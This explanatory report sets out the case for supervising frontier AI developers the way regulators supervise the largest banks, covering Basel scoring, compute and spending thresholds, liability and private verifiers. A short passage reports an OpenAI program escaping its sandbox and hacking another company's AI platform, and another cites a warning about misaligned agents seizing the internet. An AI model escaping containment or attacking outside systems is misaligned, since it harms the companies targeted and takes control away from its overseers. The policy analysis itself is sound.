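# Supervising frontier AI developers the way regulators supervise the largest banks

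## Bank supervision and frontier AI developers: the background

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by public officials who can read a bank's internal documents, question its staff and tell it to change what it does. The largest banks receive the most supervision. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, runs a program for eight of them, which together held $16.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks of the member countries. Since 2025, a few researchers have argued that governments should supervise the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a similar way.

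### What supervision is

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the researcher Peter Wills puts two powers at the core of supervision. Officials can obtain non-public information from a firm without first opening an investigation, and they can choose how to act on it, from giving informal advice to ordering the firm to delay a product.

Regulation, unlike supervision, sets general rules for every firm of a given kind. One rule requires the largest US banks to hold enough readily saleable assets to cover the cash they would expect to lose over 30 days of stress. The rule is public and applies the same formula to each bank. Supervision covers the judgments a bank has to make for itself. In the second half of 2025, for example, Federal Reserve examiners reviewed large banks' internal stress tests and the banks' assumptions about their depositors. An examiner can tell a bank that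 those assumptions are poor even if the bank satisfies the 30-day rule.

A national bank in the US needs a license, called a charter, before it can open. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, reviews the business plan, the managers and the starting capital before deciding whether to grant one. Private accounting firms do most bank auditing. A bank hires a firm to check whether its annual accounts, including the values it puts on its loans, follow accounting standards. The auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion but cannot order the bank to lend differently.

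A supervisor can ask for a bank's sales records without suspecting a crime, whereas a criminal investigation starts from a suspected offence and prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court. Employees of Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations into the practice.

The boundary between supervision and regulation is the hardest of these to draw, and lawyers disagree about where it should lie. Most US agencies make rules and decide cases at arm's length. Menand (2021) writes in *Why Supervise Banks?* that banking agencies work through informal and confidential dialogue, backed by legal powers so extensive that they seldom use them. Daniel Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, points out that the agencies have made clear that their supervisory guidance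 does not legally bind banks, but have offered little beyond generalities on how supervision and binding rules should fit together.

People also disagree about who ends up running a supervised bank. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown and the historian Sean Vanatta describe supervision as shared but unequal management of risk. In their account, bankers keep control of everyday risk-taking, while the government cannot give up control of the residual risk, which is whatever remains after the bankers have done their part. The Bank Policy Institute, the trade association of the biggest banks, complains in a passage quoted by the magazine American Affairs that supervision "has become operational control of our nation's banks." A supervised AI developer would probably make the same complaint.

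### How a bank fails

A bank borrows money, mostly from depositors, and uses it to make loans and buy bonds. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and bonds and owes $92 billion to depositors and other lenders. The remaining $8 billion belongs to its shareholders and is called its capital. If borrowers default and the loans are worth $9 billion less than the bank thought, the capital is gone and the bank owes $1 billion more than it owns. It is then insolvent, even if no depositor has tried to withdraw money.

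A bank can also run out of cash while its assets still look sufficient on paper, because many depositors can withdraw on any day, while a mortgage may take thirty years to pay back. If depositors take out $20 billion in a week and the bank must raise all of it by selling assets at 10 percent below their stated value, it has to sell about $22.2 billion of them. The $2.2 billion loss uses up more than a quarter of its capital, which gives the remaining depositors a reason to leave. Regulators measure both dangers with capital and liquidity ratios.

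Silicon Valley Bank failed this way in March 2023. It had put customers' deposits into long-dated bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and had asked for roughly $100 billion more by the morning of March 10, when California's banking regulator closed the bank. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank two days later.

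When a small bank fails, the damage falls mainly on its owners and the deposit insurer. When a very large bank cannot pay its debts, the financial firms that lend to it and trade with it also lose money. Its forced sales push down the price of bonds that other banks hold. Depositors at other banks, who cannot judge their own bank's finances, start to wonder whether it resembles the one that failed. Some of the largest banks also process payments or hold securities for thousands of clients, who could not quickly move to another provider.

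The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on September 15, 2008, showed how far such losses can spread. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. The next day, the value of its shares fell below the $1 that investors took for granted, and investors also began withdrawing cash from other money-market funds, including funds that held no Lehman debt.

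American bank supervisors traditionally call the condition they try to preserve "safety and soundness." Congress has used versions of the phrase in banking law since the 1930s without defining it exactly. In plain terms, a safe and sound bank can absorb its losses and pay its debts on time, and its managers know what risks they are taking. The Federal Reserve rates the largest banks on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and considers whether each bank could keep operating in bad conditions as well as good ones. The governance and controls rating covers some matters that are not directly financial, such as cybersecurity.

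Under a statement of operating principles from late 2025, Federal Reserve examiners now concentrate on material financial risks. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing its outstanding criticisms of banks to see which met the new standard. This change matters to anyone who wants to copy bank supervision for AI, because the worst things that could go wrong at an AI developer are mostly not financial.

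### Why the two programs exist

The Federal Reserve was supervising large American banking groups well before the 2008 financial crisis, but the crisis exposed weaknesses in its approach. Its regional Reserve Banks did much of the work, each supervising the groups headquartered in its own district, which made it harder to see when several firms were running the same risk. The Federal Reserve says it started its program for the largest firms in 2010 because the crisis had shown that supervisors needed to look further ahead, treat similar firms consistently and draw on more kinds of expertise.

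The new program brought staff from several Reserve Banks and the Board in Washington under one committee. It aimed to protect the stability of the financial system as well as the health of each bank. Examiners would compare firms with one another, and stress tests would estimate how each would fare in a severe downturn. Specialists in payments and financial markets would also contribute. A stated objective is to limit the harm to the economy if one of these firms fails, so the program's designers did not assume that supervision would always prevent failure.

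For years the program was named after that committee, the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC), and much of the literature still uses the initials. The Federal Reserve is now renaming it after the firms it covers, the global systemically important banks (GSIBs). The Federal Reserve (2025) described the change as recent in a December press release, and its *Global Systemically Important Banks* (2026) gives LISCC as the former name. At the end of January 2026, the Federal Reserve was still updating the program's staff manuals to reflect the change.

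Europe left bank supervision to national authorities, even though its largest banks operated across borders and many of its countries shared a currency. A national supervisor might go easy on a leading domestic bank, or hesitate to reveal a weakness that its own government would have to pay to fix. Ireland's rescue of its banks pushed the government's deficit to around 30 percent of national output in 2010, and the country needed an international loan before the end of the year. Banks also held large amounts of their own governments' bonds, so a government in financial trouble weakened its banks, which then needed its help.

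In June 2012, with Spain seeking up to €100 billion for its banks, euro-area leaders agreed to break this circle. They were willing to let a common rescue fund put money directly into failing banks, but only once a single supervisor was in place, because countries that might share the cost wanted supervision they could trust. The ECB took over supervision in November 2014, starting with about 120 banking groups, and national authorities still supplied much of the staff.

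Both reforms reorganized supervision that already existed. The officials had legal powers, trained examiners, and decades of records on how banks fail. A supervisor of AI developers would start without most of these.

### The AI developers and the harms at issue

Frontier AI developers are the few companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the 2025 article in which Wills set out the full proposal, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. A current list might also include xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

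Frontier AI developers build large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. A model's behavior depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on text, computer code and other data. The finished model can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. These abilities come from training rather than line-by-line programming, and a developer may learn what a model can do only by testing it. One reason such models are hard to regulate, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

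The most familiar of the harms is misuse, in which a person asks a model for help with an attack and the model is capable enough to provide it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic declined to make its Mythos model generally available because of a leap in its hacking abilities. Some people doubted the model was so dangerous, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to laissez faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argues that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft took the danger seriously enough to join Anthropic's effort to patch the weaknesses Mythos had found. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the systemically important banks to discuss the model, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

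Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. A small case, far short of a catastrophe, came to light in July 2026. An OpenAI program got out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep software away from outside systems, and went onto the web. American Banker's *AI, sometimes, is even smarter than we think it is* (2026) reports that the program then found and hacked another company's AI platform, which OpenAI had not expected. When Wills made the case for supervision, he conceded that many of the most serious risks were still speculative.

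Theft concerns the model's weights, which are a very large computer file. A thief who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and can run it on other machines and try to remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer monitor how people use that copy or withdraw it, and a supervisor's order to the developer would not affect it.

A bank supervisor worries mostly about harm that comes through the bank's own losses, so keeping the bank solvent does much to protect everyone else. A financially sound AI developer could still have its best model stolen. The danger may also begin before any product launch, because staff can use a new model inside the company without the public's knowledge. A supervisor would therefore need to examine the models and how the company handles them, and the company's accounts would show little about either.

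### Who proposed the comparison

Wills's article appeared in March 2025, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, published his shorter version. The article treats banking as the field where supervision began and proposes a similar combination of access and discretion for AI. Michael Bennett later built on Wills's work in an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The essay stresses sustained attention to one company at a time. Its notes record visits to online sources on October 15, 2025, so it was finished no earlier than that date.

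The idea reached a wider public on May 18, 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* published a commentary by Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the Wharton School. Three days later, a hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), objected that supervisors of Signature and First Republic had missed a basic mismatch between short-term borrowing and long-term lending. Conti-Brown, the co-author of the history of bank supervision, returned to the subject that August in a podcast, Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026), which also covered stress testing for AI companies.

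## The argument for supervising AI developers as large banks are supervised

Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision only when no other approach to regulation can meet their goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. He concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets all three conditions.

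Wills's argument for supervision depends on having two goals, reducing risk and keeping the benefits of innovation. If reducing risk were the only goal, a law capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model might be enough, without any supervisors. But a cap would not keep the benefits, and Wills thinks every alternative to supervision fails to meet one goal or the other.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors with discretion may treat firms arbitrarily, leave them unsure how to comply, hold back useful products or grow too friendly with the companies they watch. The danger is greater if the president can direct the regulator, who could then delay a product because its maker has fallen out with the White House. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under White House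 control. Congress gave Federal Reserve governors 14-year terms partly to make them more independent of the president, and an AI supervisor would need similar protection.

It is harder to predict whether supervision could work, partly because AI developers have no agreed measures of risk for officials to check.

### Bennett's five conditions

Bennett asks why governments watch so few industries this closely. By his count, only banking and nuclear power are fully supervised, with officials following individual firms all year. (Wills's list also includes aviation, food and drugs, and environmental protection, but he means supervision in general.) Bennett explains the pattern by five conditions: firms can game fixed rules, outsiders find the firms hard to understand, the industry changes fast, accidents are very damaging, and there are few firms to watch. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions,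 though he is surer of some than of others.

Bank capital rules show how firms can game a fixed rule. Under the first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, a bank that promised to lend a company $1 billion at any time over the next two years had to hold about $40 million of capital against the promise. A promise lasting a year or less required none. Banks therefore wrote 364-day promises and renewed them, which satisfied the rule but left the risk largely unchanged. It is harder to satisfy a supervisor who can ask for any document and question why so many promises last 364 days.

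Of the argument's premises, the claim that AI developers are prone to gaming rules has the least evidence behind it. Developers do have enough money at stake to make gaming worthwhile. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the spending of the leading developers and their cloud-computing partners in the hundreds of billions of dollars. They have also shown that they can do it. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation in a public ranking of chatbots, and released a different version to the public. But a ranking has no legal force, and developers have had few binding rules to game. Bennett admits that he does not know which features make an industry prone to gaming, or whether AI has them.

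There is much less doubt that developers are hard to understand. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, explains why in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story. Outside tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, a tester may also need to see the model's instructions, tools and permissions, the security controls around it, and the logs of what it tried to do. Even then, a serious risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that no tester tried.

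A large bank is opaque because it is sprawling and deals with nearly every other industry. But someone inside it can usually explain each position, so an examiner who reads enough files can come to understand the bank too. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, points out that large neural networks are opaque even to the people who build them. A supervisor with full access to a developer's files would learn what the company knows, which is far more than the public knows but may still not be enough.

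Banks can also fail faster than any inspection schedule allows for. Tarullo recalls that in March 2023 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer took extraordinary measures over one weekend to keep panic from spreading among mid-sized regional banks. AI developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models, but Bennett expects the most serious future risks to arise earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research. For a related reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Financial law often works that way because risky products change quickly.

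However, events can also move too fast for supervisors, as when Silicon Valley Bank, which was supervised, lost its depositors in two days. A regulator can also sometimes get constant information without relying on officials with discretion. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, looks for market manipulation by running algorithms over automated reports of securities trades. An AI regulator could collect some data in the same way, but only data in a standard form, and such software would not ask a manager why the company had overruled its safety team.

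The evidence that a failure could do great damage is historical for banks but mostly forecast for AI. Tarullo thinks it quite possible that a few of the very largest American banks would have failed in the 2008 crisis without emergency measures, especially government capital. No AI system has done damage on that scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a group of misaligned AI agents might seize much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent. But Ziegler says his team has not seen the combination of stealth and unprecedented ability that people fear. Critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety worries to win rules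 that would shield them from competition and lawsuits.

Bennett assumes that AI's risks are at least comparable to those of banking and nuclear power, but paying for supervisors can be justified even if that is quite doubtful. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $500 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $5 billion a year. Placing a hundred supervisors at each of five companies, at $500,000 per supervisor, would cost $250 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they reduced the expected loss by 5 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the cost of delaying useful products, which may be larger.

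Dedicated supervision is affordable only when there are few firms. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier, compared with 54 nuclear plants in the United States and the Federal Reserve's eight banking groups. He concedes that the number of frontier companies may grow as capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, and that a government might then need to supervise some of them more lightly.

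Koonin raises a more damaging objection, which is that AI developers can operate beyond a national supervisor's reach. Banks cannot easily leave because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its models for anyone to run. An American supervisor would also have no power over the many groups in other countries working from published methods. The threat to leave is probably weaker than it sounds for a company with its data centers, staff and biggest customers in the United States. But the lack of power over foreign developers is a real limit, and every domestic alternative to supervision shares it. Koonin still sees merit in the bank-examiner model, including its power to require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis, as long as nobody mistakes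 it for control over AI development worldwide.

### How far the comparison reaches

Even if all five premises hold, it does not follow that supervision would make AI safer. Banks could meet every condition even if supervision had not helped them, so only evidence about results can settle the question. Bennett also cautions that his method may mislead, because the banking and nuclear regimes may exist for political reasons, such as public fear of nuclear disasters, that have little to do with the conditions he lists. Two industries are also a small sample from which to infer what makes supervision suitable.

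Deposit insurance is another difference between banks and AI developers, and the five conditions don't cover it. The public backs banks through this insurance, so a bank supervisor is partly protecting a fund that would have to pay if a bank failed. AI developers have no such guarantee. One could argue that this weakens the government's case for inspecting them, or that it strengthens the case because the people harmed would have no fund to turn to.

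The comparison shows that legislatures have given officials these powers over large private companies, and that the companies have stayed in business. Bank supervision also has a long record of mistakes that an AI supervisor could study. But a resemblance between banks and AI developers cannot show that other kinds of regulation would fail, so testing Wills's claim that only supervision will work requires examining the alternatives themselves.

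### Fixed rules and published promises

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, with principles, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule for AI might require developers to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, whereas a principle might say only that models should be safe and secure. With a rule, companies know what is expected of them, and regulators can enforce it cheaply. But rules go out of date, and companies may comply only superficially or look for loopholes, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions tests.

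Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving toward rules as good practice settles and regulators gain expertise. They would rely more on rules if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could specify them, if people outside the companies could develop new measures about as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a main aim. In 2024 they did not think these conditions held overall, although they thought a government could already specify some requirements, such as what information developers must report. They also admit that the companies' poor incentives could support either approach, since a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit a rule.

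This is a good argument against relying on fixed rules now, and it supports supervision fairly directly, because someone has to decide whether a developer has kept its risks "acceptable" and needs inside information to do it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Their weakest assumption is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices before they know enough to prescribe them. If the argument is right, the need for broad discretion should shrink as the rules improve. That isn't certain, because American nuclear regulation moved the other way, from concrete rules toward principles.

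Developers write their own published safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's law, a large developer must publish its framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This costs the government little and lets outsiders hold the company to its commitments. But a developer can limit its obligations by promising little, and officials who see mainly what the company reports may not notice when it breaks a promise. Much also depends on how California implements the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

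### Liability

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful without an official telling it how. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, under which people can sue over a failure to take reasonable care, as the best basis for AI lawsuits. Negligence law can cover harm from stolen models and from models that a company uses only internally. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that this area of law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that lawsuits alone will not be enough.

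Liability can discourage research into dangers, which everyone else depends on, because a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence for the people who may later sue it. Liability also deters too little when the damages would bankrupt the developer, because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. If a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 billion. They would refuse to spend $3 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely.

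Liability can even make a company more reckless. A developer that has caused an accident that could bankrupt it may take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to pay the damages. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and insolvent American savings institutions did it with depositors' money in the 1980s.

Legislatures could fix some of these problems. Ramakrishnan considers extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors who did not use outside investigators before a catastrophe. A post on Oxford Law Blogs presents a scheme in which frontier developers would share liability, modeled on the associations that protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Each company would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety but no power to inspect them, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt them all. Ramakrishnan concludes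 that independent parties must have legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs. He leaves open whether those parties should be government officials or private firms.

### Private verifiers

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) describes calls for independent assessment from policymakers, companies and campaigners. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Private firms can pay salaries that governments cannot, and several could compete to find better tests. But the scheme is voluntary (Telecompaper, *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*), so the least careful developer could stay out.

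Evaluators' funding is another weakness. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of computing credits that METR used. Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access to models, and many of them used to work for the companies they test. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Public supervisors would also have trouble keeping up, and they would probably have smaller salaries to offer.

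Amodei's own proposal goes further and would have outside evaluators work inside AI companies for long periods, with nearly the same access as the internal risk team and freedom to publish their findings, subject to limited redactions. He cites bank supervision as a precedent. According to 凤凰网, Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean at the University of Wyoming, replies that these evaluators would lack the most important powers of bank supervisors. Supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, while the evaluators could only investigate and report. If the company also chose them and could ignore their conclusions, she says, they would look much like an internal compliance department. Hill also acknowledges that bank supervision has failed to prevent major collapses and costs enough to burden smaller competitors.

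A law could give private verifiers compulsory access and the power to delay a release. The result might resemble FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body. Private verification with these powers, combined with published frameworks and liability, would be a much stronger alternative to supervision than any of the three alone, and Wills's claim that nothing else is enough is weakest against this combination. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. An AI version would also need a public overseer, with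 enough inside knowledge to tell when the private body was making mistakes.

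## Which firms are supervised and what gives the supervisor authority

A law for supervising AI developers has to define which companies it covers and give officials legal authority over them. Bank regulators use a points score to identify the most important banking groups. They get their authority over banks from things that banks need and only governments can provide.

### How regulators score a bank

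The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets common minimum standards, designed the scoring method. The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy. It leaves out how likely the bank is to fail, so a reckless bank and a cautious one with the same business get the same score.

The Basel Committee gives a weight of 20 percent to each of five categories, most of which contain several indicators. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000. In the committee's example, a hypothetical bank with exposures (roughly, everything it has lent, invested or promised) of €2 trillion out of a total of €80 trillion scores 250 points for size.

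| Category | What regulators count | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms; debts to them; securities issued | 300; 125; 200 | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | Payments; assets held for clients; underwriting | 500; 2,000; 10 | 836.7, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; securities held for trading or sale; assets that are hard to price | 375; 400; 400 | 391.7 |
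| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities | 75; 50 | 62.5 |

The five category scores add up to 1,412.5, and their average is 282.5, which rounds to 283. A bank that scores above 130 is a GSIB, and each further 100 points moves it up a bucket, so the invented bank falls in bucket 2. According to S&P Global (2025), banks must hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of risk-weighted assets in bucket 1, 1.5 percent in bucket 2, and 2 percent in bucket 3. If the invented bank has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs another €15 billion of capital.

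The committee capped the substitutability score because banks that dominate payments or custody were scoring higher than it had intended. Without the cap, the invented bank would score 350, fall in bucket 3 and need €20 billion. The committee has kept adjusting the method since, and a revision described by JD Supra added trading volume as a thirteenth indicator from 2021.

Supervisors can also override the score, though the committee expects this to be rare. They must document their reasons, which can concern only the impact of a bank's failure. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower a bank's requirement than to raise it, which guards against favoritism toward a national champion.

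The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, publishes the resulting list each November. The 2026 list has 29 banks, with only JPMorgan Chase in bucket 4 and no bank in bucket 5, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese group MUFG moved down one. The list includes all eight American groups in the Federal Reserve's program. A 2015 Federal Reserve rule added a second formula for these eight, which takes into account how much a bank relies on short-term borrowing from other financial firms.

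The euro area uses simpler tests to decide which banks the ECB supervises directly. A bank is "significant" if it has more than €30 billion in assets. A smaller bank qualifies if it is one of the three largest in its country, if its assets exceed both €5 billion and 20 percent of national output, if it does a lot of business across borders, or if it has sought or received money from the common European rescue fund. The ECB normally hands a bank back to its national supervisor only after the bank has met none of these tests for three years in a row.

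A bank just below either threshold is still supervised, but less closely or by a different authority. A threshold for AI developers would determine whether a company had a supervisor at all, so setting it in the wrong place would matter more.

### What "systemic" means for an AI developer

Regulators could score AI developers in the same way. A company that handled 30 percent of the world's use of AI models would get 3,000 points for size, and more if its customers could not easily switch to a competitor. The score would help regulators judge what would happen if the company's service failed. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. An attacker who planted malicious messages in its training data could make software malfunction across the economy at once. This resembles a bank failure, in which trouble at one firm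 spreads to the firms that depend on it.

A developer with one very dangerous model and no customers would get a Basel score close to zero. If thieves copied the model and used it to attack hospitals, the harm would fall on outsiders while the developer and every other AI company stayed healthy. The Basel score does not measure this kind of harm, though banks can cause it too, as Wells Fargo did by opening accounts its customers did not want.

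People use "systemic risk" for both kinds of harm, which causes confusion. The European Union's AI Act defines the term broadly enough to include effects of a model's wide reach and effects on public health or security. Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, considers an even broader usage that includes social trends such as automation and the concentration of power, and argues that legislatures have to deal with those trends.

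Misuse, loss of control and theft mostly harm outsiders, so a law aimed at these risks needs a coverage test connected to what a developer's models can do. Lawmakers could still follow the Basel Committee in ignoring how well each firm manages its risks when choosing which firms to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law applied only once a model had shown dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

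### Thresholds based on computing power and revenue

Coverage under existing laws mostly depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* supports this measure because compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define and check. The paper adds that a high threshold automatically exempts small companies, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

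California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer." It becomes a "large frontier developer," with more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's legislature first based its RAISE Act on compute spending, then amended it to follow California's tests.

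The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold based on factors such as its number of users. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Commission can also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

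A December 2026 statement from Anthropic shows how outdated a fixed threshold can become. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. California's definition also counts that stage, so a difference in accounting does not explain the low figures.

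Anthropic may well remain covered. Kaplan wrote "most," and a reply to backslashN's post points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's law. But the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to Claude models below 10^26. The law would not cover a competitor that matched those models without ever training one above the threshold, even if the competitor earned billions of dollars.

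The EU's lower threshold would cover more of these models for now. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's threshold of 10^26. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, though, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had already argued in 2025 that compute thresholds would age badly. They pointed to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, partly because it spent more computation on each answer. A threshold on training ignores that computation. They also listed questions that a legal definition would have to settle:

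- If a large model writes practice material for a smaller one, does the compute used to write it count?
- If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, do they count the repeated work?
- What if a model goes on learning after release?

Developers would have reason to count in ways that kept them just under the threshold. Bank regulators also have to decide what to count. The Basel Committee found that countries disagreed over whether a bank's insurance subsidiaries belonged in its accounts for this purpose, and it decided to include insurance activities in several indicators. Reaching that decision took some negotiation, but insurance subsidiaries change less from year to year than training methods do.

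The Basel score avoids one weakness of the compute threshold because it measures shares. If every bank doubled in size, no bank's score would change. A legislature could similarly cover any developer whose biggest training run used at least a tenth as much compute as the biggest run in the industry. It would first need compute figures from every developer, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that outsiders cannot work these out. The Basel score also depends on reporting, and all the banks in the sample must submit their data, including those that turn out not to be GSIBs.

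### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on spending instead. Their sample wording covers a company if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. The list of companies spending that much changes more slowly than the list of the most capable models, and legislators without technical training can understand a spending threshold. It would also exempt startups.

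Supervision would then cover the whole company. A supervisor could ask how the company protects secret training methods, screens new employees, and uses models internally, even if none of its models had crossed a threshold. The Basel Committee likewise scores a banking group as a whole, including its subsidiaries.

A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have plenty of experience with this trick, and that banking law already treats companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to spot because there are so few developers near the frontier. This seems right for American companies, whose accounts the government can demand.

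Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. A developer might come close to the frontier cheaply by copying published methods or training on a stronger model's answers. They accept that covering only the biggest spenders would then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary. They admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

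Revenue is a worse test than spending, because a company can build powerful models before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without a product. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, California would class it as a frontier developer, but it would not face the heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention combined tests, under which a law might cover any company that either spends a certain amount or trains a model above a certain size. Such a test would have covered the makers of the 2026 Claude models because of their spending, and it could cover a developer that spent less overall but did one very large training run. It would still miss a company that built a capable model while staying under both thresholds, so the supervisor would also need the power to add companies using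 its own judgment, as the European Commission can add models.

### What banks get in return

Banks accept supervision as part of a bargain. A charter lets a bank take deposits, which are usually a cheap and steady source of money. Federal deposit insurance protects up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most customers don't need to worry whether their bank is sound. A bank that runs short of cash can borrow from the Federal Reserve if it has suitable collateral. In exchange, officials may examine the bank. If it behaves badly enough, they can end its insurance, which would drive away most of its depositors.

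These benefits also make supervision necessary. Insured depositors have little reason to watch what their bank does with their money, and a bank that can count on emergency loans may take more risk.

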